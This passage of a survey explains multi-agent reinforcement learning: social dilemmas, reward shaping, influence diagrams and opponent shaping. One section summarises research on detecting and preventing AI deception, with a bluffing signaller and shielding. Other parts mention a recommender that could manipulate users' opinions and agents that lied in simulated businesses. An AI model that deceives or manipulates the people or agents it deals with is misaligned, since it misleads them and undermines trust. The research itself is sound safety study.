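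Planning for the worst case makes sense in a zero-sum game, because the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. In the item game, both agents defect if they follow the same rule. Littman left mixed-motive games out of the 1994 paper and expected to have something to report about them by the next deadline. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he writes that these games were far subtler than he had thought, and that after several more papers he is still not sure they "can be meaningfully solved".

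Agents that share a single reward have no conflicting goals, but they still have to learn to coordinate. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) tested two kinds of Q-learner on this problem. Independent learners ignored the other agent, while joint-action learners observed its moves and kept a value for every combination of actions. In a simple game that gave both agents a reward of 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, both kinds soon learned to coordinate, and the extra information helped the joint-action learners only slightly.

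In a second game, each agent had three actions. Two of the matching combinations gave both agents a reward of 10 and the third gave 2, but if the agents aimed for different 10-point combinations, both received a penalty. If the penalty is 100 and the partner is still choosing at random, each of the two riskier actions averages −30 and the safe action averages 2/3. Both agents learn to choose the safe action, each one's choice reinforces the other's, and they keep receiving 2 instead of 10. The agents found a 10-point combination less often as the penalty increased.

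Claus and Boutilier showed that if agents share a reward and gradually stop exploring, they almost certainly end up at some equilibrium, though it may be a poor one. The decline in exploration also makes each later change in behavior slower, and Claus and Boutilier expected this guarantee of convergence to be of little practical use in complicated games.

### Improvements that lead away from equilibrium

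Many later methods adjust a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the agent's reward fastest. Two agents that do this can move steadily away from an equilibrium, even though every step is an improvement by each agent's own measure. The simplest case has one number per agent, x for agent 1 and y for agent 2, with payoffs

V1 = xy and V2 = −xy

Matching pennies has this form. Each agent shows one side of a coin, and agent 1 wins if the sides match. The agents' strategies, x and y, range from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability, because whenever one agent favors one side, the other can gain by changing its strategy.

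The slope of V1 as x changes is y, and the slope of V2 as y changes is −x. If both agents take a step of size η at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx

Against the other agent's current policy, each step helps. Agent 1 would go from xy to xy + ηy², and agent 2 from −xy to −xy + ηx². But squaring the new values and adding them gives

x′² + y′² = x² + 2ηxy + η²y² + y² − 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

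The cross terms cancel, so the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, from every starting point.

If x = y = 0.5 and η = 0.1, agent 1 moves to 0.55, which would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.275 if agent 2 stayed put. But agent 2 moves to 0.45 in the same step, and agent 1's payoff falls to 0.2475. The agents keep circling the equilibrium. Each lap takes about 63 steps and leaves them 37% further from it, until one of them reaches the limit of its range. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and adds only 3%, so smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it. If the agents take turns, and agent 2 responds to agent 1's new value, they circle without drifting outwards but never settle. They spiral inwards if each responds to the value the other is about to take, which is one reason for learning rules that anticipate other learners.

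Unstable learning and bad outcomes are separate problems. In the item game, the slope of each agent's payoff with respect to its own cooperation is −1 everywhere. Both agents move directly to mutual defection and stay there, so learning is stable even though the pair gets its worst outcome.

### Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A Q-learner that remembers earlier rounds can in principle learn to reciprocate. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) first tested such learners against tit-for-tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. Q-learning can handle an opponent that follows a fixed rule like tit-for-tat if the learner remembers the last few moves. Playing against another Q-learner was harder because the opponent kept changing and had no built-in rule that rewarded cooperation. The learners that did best remembered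 more rounds, stored their estimates in tables instead of neural networks, and explored for longer.

Sandholm and Crites's agents always learned to defect when they had no memory of past rounds. This seemed to be because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium for agents without memory. Once both agents have stopped changing, each again faces a fixed environment, so each should have found its best response to the other, and two such responses make a Nash equilibrium.

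Waltman and Kaymak showed that the argument fails. They considered two memoryless agents that seldom explore and have a learning rate of 1, so each agent's estimate of an action's value is the latest reward it got from that action. Suppose both are cooperating. Each then values cooperating at R, the reward for mutual cooperation, and defecting at P, the payoff for mutual defection, which it got the last time it defected. Defecting now would earn T, the temptation payoff, but each agent keeps cooperating because its estimate for defecting stays out of date until it defects again.

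A single exploratory defection destroys mutual cooperation. The other agent receives S, the payoff for cooperating alone, and starts to defect. The first agent's reward for defecting then drops to P, the payoff when both defect. It goes back to cooperating, receives S, and then defects again. Three rounds after the first defection, both agents are defecting and value cooperating at S. They can return to cooperation only if both explore it in the same round, because an agent that cooperates alone receives S again.

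Which state lasts longer depends on how the agents explore. Under Boltzmann exploration, the chance of trying an action that looks worse shrinks exponentially as the gap between the estimates grows. Cooperation ends when one agent overcomes a gap of R − P, and defection ends when two agents each overcome a gap of P − S at once. As exploration fades, the agents therefore settle on cooperation if

R − P > 2(P − S)

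If a favour takes c from the giver's reward and adds b to the receiver's, the agents should end up cooperating only when b > 3c. In the item game b is only 2c, so they should end up defecting. Under ε-greedy exploration, where an agent picks an action at random with a small fixed probability ε, the sizes of the payoff differences don't matter. Defection always wins because both agents acting at random at the same time is much rarer than one doing so alone.

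Waltman and Kaymak then ran 50 simulations of half a million rounds for each setting, including slower learning rates that the proof does not cover.

| S, P, R, T | R − P | 2(P − S) | Boltzmann, α = 1 | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | 7 | 4 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
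| 0, 3, 6, 10 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last four columns give the number of runs that ended in mutual cooperation. The columns for α = 1 fit the theory well. Slow learning changes the results a good deal. In the second row, Boltzmann agents go from nearly always cooperating to almost never cooperating. Whether two such agents cooperate can therefore depend on settings that an engineer might pick for convenience, so it is risky to generalise from an experiment with a single setting.

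Later work found a similar sensitivity. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* attributes some cooperation between two ε-greedy learners to the randomness of the learning process itself. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, from June 2026, summarizes earlier research as showing that independent Q-learners can reach cooperation under the right conditions but are prone to cascades of defection. Memory adds possible outcomes. For players that remember one round of the repeated game, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four types of symmetric equilibrium: both players cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use policies that fix each other's payoff.

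### When agents have to learn how to defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects with a single action, but a fishing fleet shows restraint or greed through its pattern of behavior over a season. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built games in which agents have to learn such patterns from scratch. These sequential social dilemmas are Markov games in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. To check whether a game qualifies, a researcher picks some cooperative and some defecting policies, lets them play each other, and measures the average rewards for mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P), being exploited (S) and exploiting the other agent (T). R must be greater than P, S, and the average of T and S, which is what agents would get by taking turns at exploiting each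 other. Agents must also have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

In the first of these games, Gathering, two agents move around a small grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick up. Apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire at the other agent is to have the apples to oneself. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of eight possible actions from an image of the agent's surroundings. Each treated the other as part of the environment, so its environment changed as the other learned. Leibo and colleagues accepted this non-stationarity as realistic because they wanted to see how such learners behave, not to find a better algorithm.

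Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under different conditions and measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in play. The agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. The researchers then matched policies from the harsh and mild conditions against each other. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent did better under mutual aggression than as the only peaceful agent, because two aggressive agents keep removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples.

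In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents chase a prey. When one catches it, every agent close enough receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Agents cooperate by hunting together. Some pairs learned to find each other first and then hunt, while in others one agent found the prey and waited for its partner. Agents cooperated more when the bonus for joint captures was larger, and when they could be farther from the capture and still receive a reward.

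Some settings of Wolfpack also have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the two games can look the same in a payoff table. But agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but it has to track a moving rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone because it takes coordination. They compared only two network sizes, with two small hidden layers in the standard version, so the result is weak evidence of how far the effect extends. Still, it is evidence against any general rule that more capable agents cooperate more, or that they cooperate less.

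In both games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more, even though patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking takes time that the agent could spend picking apples, and the benefit comes only after the rival is gone. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

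In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to groups of five, using two further games. Agents can exhaust a resource in Harvest and leave necessary work to others in Cleanup. In both games, defecting brings an immediate reward, while the damage to the group builds up slowly.

In Harvest, an apple grows back only if others remain nearby. With three or more neighbouring apples, the chance is 5% per step, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With one neighbour it takes 200 steps, and a patch that the agents have stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains most in the short term by picking as fast as it can. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and each round starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. An agent has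 to leave the field to clean the river, and the others can then eat the apples that result.

To confirm that these were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect and compared the rewards. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean. Agents trained on their own rewards by a standard deep-learning method failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Any agent could punish another by giving up 1 unit of reward to reduce the other's by 50, but these agents made no effective use of this.

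### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The agents in all these experiments do what their rewards encourage, so an obvious remedy is to change the rewards. The simplest change is to give every agent the group's total as its reward. That removes the conflict of interest but makes learning difficult. Suppose 100 agents pair up and play the item game. The group's total is 100 plus the number of agents that cooperate, so an agent that switches to cooperation adds 1. If the other 99 are still choosing at random, their choices typically move the total by about 5 in either direction, and the agent can hardly detect its own effect. An agent may also receive a high reward for doing nothing while the others work. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* points out that in a large communications network, each router would need to know the throughput of the whole network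 at every step.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a better version in the late 1990s, now known as the difference reward. Let G be the group's total reward and z the list of all agents' actions. Agent i receives

D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a fixed default)

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the Wonderful Life reward, after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been if he had never been born. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in its action changes D_i and G by the same amount. An agent therefore can't lower the group's reward by raising its own. Subtracting also removes much of the noise from the other agents. In the item game, with keeping the item as the default, D_1 = (2 + p1 + p2) − (2 + p2) = p1. Cooperating now raises agent 1's reward by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, and agent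 2's actions don't affect that reward.

According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents usually learn far better from this reward than from the group's total. Subtracting other terms also works, provided the agent can't influence them. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes one such reward, the Aristocrat utility, which compares the agent's action with its average action. It gives a clearer signal but is harder to compute. In general, no reward can be both perfectly aligned with the group's goal and free of noise from other agents.

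The method needs someone who can define G, estimate what would have happened without each agent, and set every agent's reward. That is reasonable when one company runs all the routers in a network, but much less so when the agents have different owners. An agent with a difference reward hands over its item whatever the other agent does, so against a selfish agent it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An owner who cares only about its own agent's original payoff therefore does better by leaving its agent selfish. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other owner does the same, and 3 instead of 2 if the other owner uses the difference reward. The choice between reward functions is then a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the item game.

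### Penalties for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues borrowed their repair from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes in either direction. In a group of N agents with rewards r_1 to r_N, agent i acts as if it received

U_i = r_i − e/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − g/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents. The first penalty grows as others get ahead of agent i, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The second grows as agent i gets ahead of others, and they compare it to guilt. The weights that worked best in their experiments were e = 5 and g = 0.05.

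In a game with many steps, agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time. A lead therefore reduces the agent's reward at every step until it fades, so even a small guilt weight can matter. If totals faded by 3% a step, a guilt weight of 0.05 would give an agent one apple ahead of everybody a total penalty of 0.05/0.03, or about 1.7, which is more than the apple was worth.

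In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty collected many apples, and two of the agents regularly cleaned the river. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that produces apples for others. The envy penalty did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, the guilt penalty gave only a small improvement, but a single agent with the envy penalty was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

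In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. The penalties apparently help because they arrive at the moment of over-use or free-riding, long before the apples run out, so the agent does not have to connect an early action with a much later loss.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with guilt can be exploited. Guilt produced cooperation only when a large share of the group had it. If agent 1 in the item game has a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, and agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 values defecting at 3 − 0.5·3 = 1.5 and cooperating at 2, so it cooperates. It continues to do so as long as agent 2 cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. Agent 2 can therefore cooperate in only 70% of rounds and still receive cooperation in all of them, averaging 2.3 a round while agent 1 averages 1.4. An envy weight of 0.5 for agent 1 would raise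 the threshold from two-thirds to five-sixths, which limits the exploitation but doesn't prevent it. If both agents start out defecting, guilt gives neither a reason to stop, since neither is ahead.

### Agents that learn to pay one another

With difference rewards and inequity aversion, a designer decides how the agents' rewards should change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let the agents work this out themselves. Each agent has a policy and also an incentive function, a separate neural network that looks at what the other agents do and decides how much reward to send each of them. Agent j learns from

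total reward of j = reward from the environment + payments from all other agents

The incentive function has a different goal, which is to maximise what the payer earns from the environment after the others have learned from its payments, minus a cost for the payments. Yang and colleagues compute the benefit of a slightly higher payment by a chain of two effects:

effect on payer = (effect of payment on j's new policy) × (effect of j's new policy on payer's reward)

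This is the indirect part of the first section's formula for dV1/dp1, with a payment in place of agent 1's cooperation. The payer must know or estimate how the other agent learns, so it no longer treats that agent as a fixed part of the environment.

Simply adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner works poorly, because the learner looks for rewards within the current run of the game, while giving a reward has an effect only in later runs, after the recipient has changed its policy. Yang and colleagues showed the difference in a game called Escape Room, where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only while another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners never managed this and ended with negative total rewards. Learners with a "give reward" action succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Agents with incentive functions came close to the maximum total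 of 9, and close to the maximum of 8 in a version where two agents have to pull the lever for a third. They also did well in a two-agent version of Cleanup, where one agent learned to clean the river and the other collected almost all the apples and gave rewards to the cleaner. Their total reward was close to that of agents trained centrally to maximise the joint reward.

Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when they compute the effects exactly. The item game suggests why, because any payment above 1 makes cooperating worthwhile in that game. If both agents pay 1.1 for each act of cooperation, both cooperate, the payments cancel, and each earns 2.

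When Yang and colleagues paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated for the payments while the payer defected. In the item game, a payer that defects and pays 1.1 for the other's cooperation earns 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, and the recipient earns 1.1. Compared with mutual defection, the payer gains 0.9 and the recipient 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, while the extorter with a factor of 3 gained three times as much as the other player. Because the recipient still gains, as it would under extortion, a learner that follows its own reward has no reason to refuse. Together the two agents earn 3, compared with 4 under mutual cooperation.

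The payments were also less reliable than the final scores suggest. Yang and colleagues tested the paying agent with scripted partners at intervals during training in Cleanup. At first it paid much more for cleaning that removed waste than for cleaning that missed. Late in training, when its real partner hardly ever missed, it began to pay for misses as well. Unlike a binding contract, the method does not oblige an agent to keep paying. Recipients in these experiments could not refuse payments, and Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others. The method also lets every agent directly change the reward that another agent learns from, so an owner who allows helpful payments has to allow harmful ones through the same channel.

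## Diagrams that show which agents must be analysed together, 2003 to 2025

Researchers who train several agents together often learn only afterwards which agents influenced one another. In a separate line of work, researchers try to determine this in advance by drawing a diagram of what each agent observes and what its payoff depends on. The diagram shows an engineer which decisions to analyse separately and which to analyse together.

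Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended a tool from the 1980s for planning one agent's decisions. Their diagrams have three kinds of node:

- A chance node is something that no agent chooses, such as the weather. It comes with known probabilities.
- A decision node is a choice that belongs to one agent.
- A utility node is one agent's payoff, or part of it.

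An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the node's value depends on the node at the other end. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the other node's value when it chooses. If there is no link, the agent chooses without knowing that value.

A decision rule gives the probability of each action at a decision, for each observation the agent might make there. An agent's policy is a set of decision rules, one for each of its decisions. Once every decision has a rule, the decisions work like chance nodes, and an analyst can calculate each agent's average payoff.

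In the first example in Koller and Milch's 2001 version, Alice considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden because it blocks the sea view from a patio she may build, and the patio would be worth more to her with the view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick but not whether Alice poisoned it, and he can pay a tree doctor. Alice has to predict when Bob would call the doctor, because that affects whether the poison works. Bob doesn't have to predict what Alice would do, because once he knows the tree is sick, its chance of survival doesn't depend on the cause.

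### A test for strategic relevance

One decision relies on another if a change in the other's rule alone can turn the best rule for the first into one that is no longer best. The other decision is then strategically relevant to the first. Koller and Milch's test for this, called s-reachability, uses only the arrows. To find out whether Bob's decision could matter to Alice's:

1. Add an imaginary parent to Bob's decision node, representing the rule he follows.
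2. Treat as known everything Alice observes when she decides, and the action she takes.
3. Check whether information can still pass from the imaginary node to any of Alice's utility nodes that her decision affects.

Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless somebody already knows the value of the node in between. Two causes of the same effect, however, are connected only if somebody knows the effect. For example, rain and the use of a garden sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

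Running the test on every pair of decisions produces a relevance graph, with an arrow from each decision to the ones it relies on. If the graph has no cycles, an engineer can start with a decision that relies on no others, find its best rule, then move to decisions that rely only on those already solved. Each step is a single-agent problem. The engineer has to solve decisions on a cycle jointly, but can still handle each such group separately from the rest.

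Analysing agents in small groups can save a lot of work. Koller and Milch imagined a road with plots of land on both sides. Each owner sees what the neighbours to the north have built, but not what the owners opposite and to the south will build. Owners opposite each other form a cycle, so the analysis runs from south to north, two owners at a time. A game with 34 owners took about an hour and 21 minutes to solve. The full tree of possible outcomes would have 3⁶⁸ end points, or about 3 × 10³².

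### Two taxis

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give an example without a cycle. Two self-driving taxis from different companies arrive one after the other, and each chooses between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. Suppose a taxi alone at a hotel earns 5 at the expensive one and 3 at the cheap one. If both choose the same hotel, each earns 2 at the expensive one or 1 at the cheap one.

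The second taxi can see where the first has stopped, and the first taxi's rule could affect the second taxi's payoff only through that position, so the path is blocked. The second taxi goes to the unoccupied hotel. The first taxi can't see the second one's choice, so it relies on the second taxi's rule. The engineer therefore solves the second taxi's decision first. Given that rule, the first taxi earns 5 at the expensive hotel and 3 at the cheap one, so it picks the expensive one.

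Solving the decisions in this order also rules out empty threats. Suppose the second taxi threatens to stop at the expensive hotel whatever happens. If the first taxi believes this, it should choose the cheap hotel, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, the second would earn more by going to the cheap one.

### A job applicant and a hiring program

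The same paper also has an example with a cycle. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring program is then told whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add payoffs in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard worker. Both types are equally common.

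The worker relies on the program's policy, which determines whether a degree leads to a job. The program also relies on the worker's policy, even though it sees whether the worker got a degree, because what the degree reveals about the worker's type depends on that policy. A degree proves that the worker is hard-working if only hard workers study, but reveals nothing about type if everybody does. The program should hire whenever the chance of a hard worker is above 1/3, but it can't work out that chance without knowing the worker's policy.

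Solving the two decisions separately fails. If the program assumes that only hard workers study, it will hire only graduates. A lazy worker then earns 3 by studying and 0 otherwise, so lazy workers study too, which makes the assumption false. Analysing the decisions jointly gives three kinds of equilibrium.

| Who goes to university | Whom the program hires | Worker's average payoff | Firm's average payoff |
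|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 | 0.5 |
| Everybody | All graduates, and at most 60% of any others | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The firm earns 0.5 in every case, so it gains nothing from seeing degrees. If the program couldn't see them, it would hire everybody, nobody would study, and the worker would always earn 5. Removing that information link would also remove the cycle, since the program would no longer need to predict the worker's policy.

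### Externality without strategic relevance

The item game from the first section has a large externality, but defecting is dominant, so neither agent's decision is strategically relevant to the other's. An engineer who studied each agent separately would correctly predict that both defect, but would miss that both could do better. The hiring example is the reverse, because the firm's payoff depends on whom it hires and not on whether the worker studied, but the program still has to predict the worker's policy.

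The test nevertheless finds a cycle in the item game, because each payoff depends on both choices and neither agent sees the other's choice first. Koller and Milch proved that if the test finds no open path, the other decision is irrelevant whatever the payoffs and probabilities are. If it finds one, the decision is relevant for some payoffs and probabilities, though perhaps not for those in the game being analysed. The graph can therefore rule out the need to analyse two agents together, but can't confirm it.

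Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a game about cyber-attacks that has a cycle for the same reason. Two governments each use a program that decides whether to attack the other. Attacking gains nothing if the other side holds back, but it is better than holding back if the other side attacks. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but attacking becomes the best response if there is even a tiny chance that the other program will attack by mistake.

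The cycle in the item game matters only when the game is repeated, because each agent's best choice then depends on how the other will respond.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

In 2023 Hammond and colleagues turned these diagrams into causal games, in which every arrow stands for a causal link. A modeller can then calculate the effects of an outside change to part of the game. They also added a node for each decision rule and for each set of payoffs or probabilities. Arrows between these nodes show what each agent takes into account when it chooses its decision rules. The modeller can therefore distinguish a change made after the agents have fixed their decision rules from one they know about beforehand and can adapt to.

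The second equilibrium in the hiring game, where half of the hard workers study, shows why the difference matters.

| What happens | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|
| The worker is seen to have gone to university | 4 |
| Somebody sends a random worker to university without telling the firm | 3.5 |
| The worker stayed away, but would have earned this by going | 3.33 |
| A lottery decides who goes, and the program keeps its old rule | 3.75 |
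| A lottery decides who goes, and the program adapts | 4.25 |

Hammond and colleagues calculate the first and last of these, and the others follow from the same payoffs. In this equilibrium only hard workers study, so a worker who chose university had the lower cost of 1. If someone else sent the worker there, the worker may be lazy, which lowers the average payoff to 3.5. The third row is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened given what did happen. Two-thirds of the workers who stayed away are lazy, so university would have cost them more on average.

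The last two rows describe the same lottery. Once the program learns of it, a degree no longer carries any information, so the program hires everybody. An engineer who tested the lottery with the program's policy frozen would underestimate the worker's payoff by 0.5.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams for a single decision. In one example, a program that recommends posts could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. The diagram represents those opinions as a chance node, which responds to posts in a fixed way. If the user noticed the manipulation and began to choose posts differently, the user would be a second agent, and the diagram would need another decision node.

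Counterfactuals are harder when the change would have led the agents to choose different policies. The modeller then has to decide which equilibrium they would have reached, and how much to infer about it from what actually happened. Hammond and colleagues mostly let all the agents choose again from scratch, and acknowledge that this can discard useful information.

### Signals, disclosure and deception

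The worker in the hiring game influences the program only through what a degree reveals. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) describes an algorithm that searches a diagram for motives of this kind. In a two-round game between an employer and a worker, the algorithm found that the worker has a reason to signal its type through its effort, and that the employer can use its first offer to learn the worker's type before making the second.

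An agent can also gain by choosing which facts to disclose. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player picks the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. The other player reveals information that raises one option's guaranteed payoff, so the cautious player switches to that option, and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

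Deception also requires a false belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Francis Rhys Ward and others had proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. A signaller deceives a target about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the statement, and it is false.
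3. The signaller does not believe the statement.

The definition infers an agent's beliefs and intentions from its behaviour, without looking inside the agent. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. It intentionally causes an outcome if it chose its policy to get that outcome. The test is whether it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

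Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game that has the same diagram as the hiring game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

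A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. The weak signaller would rather retreat if the target were never going to attack, so it defends to prevent an attack. Since it would defend whether it was strong or weak, it does not count as believing that it is strong. The bluff raises the signaller's average payoff from 2.8 to 2.9 and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9. The target is still playing its best response, because 90% of the signallers that defend are strong.

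Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to prevent this. The first trains the signaller as if its action could not affect the target's decision, so it learns to do what suits its type, which is honest. The second, called shielding, checks each improved policy found in training across every possible situation and accepts it only if it never deceives. The signaller learned the best honest policy with either method, but learned to bluff with neither.

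The two methods gave different results in a second game. The signaller sees a number and sends a report to the target, which bets on what the number is. The signaller usually earns a reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. The first method cuts off all influence, so it prevents useful communication as well as deception. This removed the signaller's only way to earn a reward, so it learned nothing, whereas with shielding it learned to report honestly.

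These tests were very small. The target's policy stayed fixed, each game had one step, and shielding needed a safe policy to start from. Checking every situation is also impractical for agents with open-ended tasks, such as the agents that lied while running simulated businesses in 2026.

### What the modeller has to know

All of these methods start from a finished diagram, so the modeller must already know who the agents are, what each one wants, what it can observe and which variables affect which others. The payoffs and probabilities have to come from data or experts. Algorithms that try to recover the arrows from data can be unstable, and observation alone may reveal only part of the diagram. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, found that practical applications remain limited despite advances in theory.

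Hammond and colleagues apply their method to the British home insurance market, where the parties are fairly easy to list. Two insurers set prices for a customer who either shops around or tends to renew. Even there, the model assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and how common each type of customer is. Vonk and colleagues describe a variant for agents that are unsure which graph is correct, but it applies only when no agent's decision directly affects another's, which excludes both the taxis and the hiring program.

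Koller and Milch also pointed out that their diagrams suit games in which the same decisions come up every time. If an early choice determines which later decisions arise, a straightforward diagram can be exponentially larger than the game tree. An agent that can write to anyone, hire a helper or start a new project creates this problem constantly.

The modeller must also specify how the agents choose their policies. Modellers usually assume that each agent plays a best response to the others. Hammond and colleagues allow other assumptions, such as that agents settle for a payoff close to the best. If the agents are still learning, the modeller would need to know how each one learns.

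## Agents that steer each other's learning, 2018 to 2026

An agent that knows how another agent learns can choose its behaviour to influence what the other learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agents' interests partly agree. Press and Dyson's extorter shaped its opponent with a fixed policy that a person had worked out in advance. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built agents that find such policies themselves, and have studied what happens when two of these agents interact.

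### What a predictable learner gives away

Many learning methods come with a guarantee about regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other agent's moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. This guarantee holds whatever the other agent does, so it seems to protect against manipulation.

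Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an agent, which they call the optimiser, can earn if it knows that its opponent learns in this way. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which the optimiser would earn if it announced a policy and the learner then played a best response. This value is never lower than what the optimiser earns in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher.

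The optimiser can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as each of the learner's actions is the single best reply to something the optimiser might do. The optimiser repeatedly plays the policy it would commit to as a Stackelberg leader, without announcing it, and adjusts it slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. Each round in which the learner does something else adds to the learner's regret, so such rounds become rare.

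The optimiser can earn even more against some learners. Several standard no-regret methods nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues show how to exploit this in a small game. The table below gives that game with one small payoff set to 0.1, and each cell lists the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
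| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. If the optimiser announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the optimiser gets −2. If it announces that it will play Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the optimiser more than 0 on average.

Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Over those rounds Left would have earned the learner 50, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns nothing. The optimiser then plays Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left's total falls to 0 within 50 rounds, while Middle's rises by 1 a round from −500 and reaches 0 only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds,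 and the optimiser earns 2 in each of them, or 0.9 a round over the whole game.

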